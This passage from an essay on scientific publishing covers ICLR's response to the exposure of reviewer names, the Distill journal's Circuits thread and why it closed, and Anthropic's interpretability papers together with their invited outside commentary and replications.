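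The conference was in the middle of its discussion period, so anyone with the names could still pressure reviewers to change their scores. ICLR froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion began, and gave each paper a new area chair. Restoring the scores undid legitimate changes along with any that reviewers had made under pressure. ICLR decided against starting again with new reviewers because of the work involved. Instead, the new area chairs had to judge how each discussion would have ended, using the original reviews and whatever the authors and reviewers had written since. In March 2026, ICLR reported that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance had been similar to previous years. That is reassuring about the decisions overall, but it doesn't show whether the decision on each paper was right.

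ICLR and OpenReview banned the person who had spread the names, and ICLR rejected the submissions of community members it found had colluded or harassed others. The fault affected many other conferences. NeurIPS warned in *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* that it would treat any use of the leaked names as a serious violation. ACL, which runs conferences on language technology, threatened offenders with rejection and multi-year bans.

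A conference that never published its reports would have been just as vulnerable to having its reviewers' names exposed, since the platform stores them either way. But ICLR let outsiders comment during review, which gave the attacker somewhere to post the names. Distill reviewers who signed their reports had no anonymity to lose, while those who chose to stay anonymous depended on the journal to protect them.

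The exposure also drew attention to how much of the field relies on one platform. In December 2025, NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community’s Infrastructure* (2025) announced a $500,000 donation to help OpenReview hire staff, strengthen its security and guard against manipulation. The signatories of *A Message from AI Research Leaders* committed another $1 million.

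## What interpretability researchers kept after Distill stopped

### The Circuits thread

Distill's best-known interpretability work, a thread called "Circuits" that ran from March 2020 to April 2021, appeared under looser rules than the journal's ordinary articles. The researchers wanted to understand InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, by studying its roughly 10,000 neurons one at a time. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from earlier units into a single output. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that does something recognisable, such as detecting a curve. An article might cover only one family of neurons, a much smaller topic than a machine-learning paper usually has.

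Distill invited short articles for the thread and asked readers to treat them as early-stage, exploratory research. People could suggest an article in an open channel on Slack, a group-chat service. Researchers who already had articles in the thread decided whether to include it, and an uninvolved editor decided only if they disagreed. The editors also planned to publish critical comments by experts in neighbouring fields. They described the format as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of essays, and admitted that it might be terrible.

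The thread's contents page lists nine articles and no separate comments, but the thread's authors received criticism in other ways. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) thank dozens of people in *Zoom In*, the thread's opening essay, including three members of the Slack channel who gave detailed feedback. They also thank Brian Wandell for challenging them in 2019 over not using tuning curves, which show how a neuron's response changes as the stimulus varies. They think his challenge made their work much stronger. The essay's evidence for curve detectors now includes a test of this kind, in which rotating an image gradually silences one detector and activates the next.

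Readers know about Wandell's criticism only because the authors mentioned it. The page for *Zoom In* has no link to a reviewer report, while Distill's article on attribution baselines links to three. A report could still exist in the essay's repository, but the thread's rules did not call for one. The influence of "Circuits" is therefore weak evidence for the value of publishing reports. It is better evidence for the value of short articles and open discussion, though the thousands of hours the authors spent studying neurons may explain more of that influence than either.

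*Zoom In* also explains that interpretability was hard to referee because researchers had no shared standard for judging it. Some wanted to score methods on a benchmark, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed studying networks as biologists study organisms, by making claims that an experiment could disprove. Someone who understands a circuit, for example, should be able to predict what editing its connections will do. Another research group can test that prediction by running the experiment, which a referee can't do just by reading the manuscript.

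### The argument for closing the journal

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus and said they might extend it indefinitely. They had come to think that most authors should self-publish.

Distill's editors concluded that the journal's name had not made unusual work more respectable. In their experience, liberal institutions took good interactive articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones were unmoved even when a journal published them. The editors gave no figures, and testing the claim would require comparing how hiring and grant committees treated similar work inside and outside Distill. Committees may also need more than a few years to change their habits. Still, the editors had worked unpaid for years on the opposite theory, so their change of mind deserves some weight.

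Distill's editors also thought that effort and skill, not a lack of venues, limited the number of articles. Few people can do both the science and the design, and Distill published only 32 entries even though it offered a venue, a template and a lot of help. The low count fits the editors' explanation but doesn't prove it, because they also turned down good submissions and had little time to handle the rest. After the hiatus, authors could still use Distill's template, and some kept making similar articles. The most prominent came from Anthropic, the AI company where Olah went to work, whose researchers could presumably make them as part of their jobs. This suggests that paid time matters more than a journal, at least for people who are already well known.

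The conflict between mentoring authors and judging their work is the best-supported part of the argument, since it had already forced the 2018 reform. The editors added that mentoring works best when the mentor and author share interests and the mentor takes on only as many people as they can help. A journal has to deal with whoever submits. But this is a reason to separate mentoring from judging, which a journal could do by leaving authors to design their own diagrams.

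Several volunteers had burned out. The editors blamed this partly on conflicting and unreachable goals, and not on the public reports. They wanted to write beautiful articles themselves while running an independent venue, and they held every submission to an extremely high standard without settling how much help they owed its author.

The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) also reviews in GitHub issues, and it outlasted Distill. Its reviewers mostly check whether research software works and is adequately documented, and nobody has to spend 50 hours redesigning the article. JOSS's survival suggests that public review is manageable when the rest of the work is manageable too. Public review may still have been harder at Distill, because a checklist like JOSS's works better for software than for an explanation.

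The editors said the benefits of peer review included filtering papers, catching unreliable results and giving junior researchers feedback. They added that journals can push rival groups to engage with each other's criticism, and that double-blind review may make decisions fairer. But they doubted that conventional review was the most effective way to get these benefits, or that it was worth the effort. They argued that for every paper on an urgent public question such as COVID, there are thousands whose only audience is the few researchers whom journals ask to review them.

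They preferred to concentrate reviewing on important or controversial papers. Their discussion article had convinced them that reviewers will put in "orders of magnitude more energy" when a paper matters to the field and their comments count as a scientific contribution. For most other papers they recommended self-publication, which is fast and lets authors use any format. They also thought it improved incentives, because authors who ask colleagues for comments want to move quickly, and the colleagues are trying to help someone they know rather than deciding whether to accept a paper.

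Asking experts for feedback works well for authors who know many of them, but a student with no colleagues in the field has few people to ask. Distill's editors listed feedback for junior researchers among the things journals provide. They said they wanted to pursue that aim in more effective ways, but did not set out a replacement.

### Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021) applied the circuits approach to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The researchers all worked at Anthropic, which published the article on a new website, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

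The researchers behind the Transformer Circuits Thread write on its front page that the Distill thread inspired the project and that they would previously have submitted their work to the journal. With Distill on hiatus, they followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who had given projects such as "World Models" their own websites. The Bau Lab, a research group that teaches interpretability, also tells its students that Anthropic's papers grew out of the Distill thread.

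Distill's editors had recommended neutral websites, partly because an organisation's own blog could put off co-authors from elsewhere. The researchers who publish on the Transformer Circuits Thread kept Distill's interactive format and its practice of adding related articles to a growing collection, but the site belongs to Anthropic, so they gave up the neutral venue.

Interpretability researchers have since published some work that is even less formal than a Distill thread. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) is a set of short notes on developing ideas, including some the team never expects to turn into a paper. The researchers ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. This is similar to Distill's warning that articles in "Circuits" were exploratory, but the similarity could easily be a coincidence, since scientists have long shared rough results with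 colleagues.

### Invited comments and replications

*Zoom In* had described neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic used very small networks to study a likely cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and tolerates some interference between them. They invited outside researchers to comment on their paper and published the comments at the end, often with a reply. They credited the "Circuits" thread and Distill's discussion article for the idea of publishing comments this way.

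Several commenters, including researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, repeated some of the experiments without using the authors' code. Tom McGrath of DeepMind also solved the smallest case exactly, in which a network has to represent two features with a single number. The network can give the features opposite weights, so that the sign shows which one is present. McGrath found another solution, in which both features have a weight of about 1/√2 and the network confuses them. This happens when both features are important and often present. The authors replied that they had not realised this could happen unless the features were correlated.

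The authors invited comments from people with whom they had already discussed their preliminary results. The comments mostly confirm or extend the paper, and none criticizes its central claim as directly as Nakkiran criticized the title of the 2019 Distill paper. The early discussions may have resolved the serious objections before publication, or the authors may have invited people who were already sympathetic.

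Other replications appeared on separate websites. In 2025, Anthropic published its work on circuit tracing, which maps the steps inside a language model that lead to an answer. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood. In a larger project, Lindsey, Ameisen and researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind replicated and extended the work. Lindsey and Ameisen had led the original research, so this test was less independent than one run entirely by outsiders. Scientists were replicating each other's work long before Distill existed, so neither project by itself is evidence of Distill's influence.

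### The 2026 workspace paper

In July 2026, Anthropic again published outside comments, this time on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper reports that Anthropic's language model Claude keeps a small set of concepts available to reason with and put into words, while most of its processing does not involve them. The researchers compare this with global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems.

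Their method is called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ of the network, it calculates

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the network's internal state at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text, and *h*(final, *t*′) is its state at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first state would alter the second. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 text samples, then use the result to turn any internal state into a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to use, now or later.

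Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which Claude must say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. An internal pattern for "spider" appears while Claude is working, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

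Anthropic chose the commenters and published their commentary as a separate document. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes commentary by two neuroscientists, four researchers on AI consciousness and welfare, and Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired much of the research. They exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June, and Anthropic's researchers changed the paper partly in response. They objected that the draft had not shown information entering Claude's workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing way, as it does in humans. In later analyses, early layers represented the ambiguity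 in ambiguous evidence, but the workspace quickly settled on one interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache also thought that about 25 simultaneous concepts was a lot, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Further analysis suggested that these concepts were often different words for the same few ideas, around six in total.

Dehaene and Naccache left their original objections in the published comment and added the new findings in italics, so readers can see what each criticism led to. In a Distill repository, that might require comparing a report with the revision history. The document includes only the finished comments, without the correspondence behind them. Dehaene and Naccache also had a stake in the result, since it extended their own theory to machines, and they called it a landmark in consciousness research.

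The researchers who study AI consciousness and welfare were more doubtful about the comparison with the brain. In the traditional theory, the workspace connects separate modules that each do a sophisticated job, but Anthropic had not shown that Claude contains such modules. If it doesn't, it is unclear what broadcasting to the whole system would mean. They found the case for a global workspace inconclusive but still thought the research was highly significant.

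After Anthropic gave him an early draft, Nanda tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, whose numerical settings anyone can download. He and two junior researchers used 25 text samples instead of 1,000 and reproduced several of the main effects, though some were weaker. They failed to replicate the poetry and arithmetic experiments, which he thought could be due to mistakes in their set-up or Qwen's weaker abilities. In the factual-recall experiment, replacing the final answer worked better than replacing the intermediate step, so the result did not clearly show step-by-step reasoning. He suspected that their questions had been too easy.

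In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda said he was convinced that the model has a kind of working memory and that the lens is a useful way to read it, but he was less sure how well the lens would work in safety audits. He declined to judge the comparison with consciousness. Publishing the failed replications alongside the successful ones makes his overall endorsement more credible. But he was not a complete outsider, because he had co-written the thread's 2021 article on transformers while at Anthropic.

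### Choosing one's own critics

The workspace paper shows why self-publication appeals to researchers. Anthropic published it about six weeks after the exchange with Dehaene and Naccache began, whereas ICLR's 2027 schedule allows 12 weeks between the submission deadline and the decisions. The web version has an interactive tool for exploring the lens's output, which a PDF could not include. Anthropic also released code and an online demonstration for open-weight models, so people it had not invited could try the method.

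Authors who submit an interpretability paper to ICLR don't choose its reviewers, and the conference publishes the reviewers' reports on OpenReview even if it rejects the paper. Anthropic's researchers can consult people with rare expertise and give them advance access, but the company decides whom to ask, and no acceptance decision depends on their comments. Readers can examine the invited commenters' arguments but can't tell who else Anthropic considered.

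Uninvited criticism of the workspace paper appeared elsewhere. The newsletter AXR Lab summarises objections by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argued that the logit lens, an older and simpler technique, already captures much of the same structure. Hoel also objected that Anthropic's own code, when run on open-weight models, did not show the clear division into input, workspace and output layers that the paper describes.

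Nanda's commentary partly supports both objections. He pointed out that versions of the new lens restricted to a single word were only slightly better than the old one in the paper's own comparisons, and that most of the new lens's advantage came from including later words. In his replication, Qwen's layers also formed less distinct bands than Claude's. Hoel and Nanda disagree mainly about what this means. Hoel treats the missing structure as evidence against the theory, while Nanda expects some differences in a weaker model and gives more weight to experiments in which changing an internal concept changes the answer.

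Anthropic's commentary document contains only invited contributions and does not include Hoel's objections. At Distill, a reader could have raised them as a GitHub issue, and the editors could have displayed them in the article's margin if the authors did not respond.
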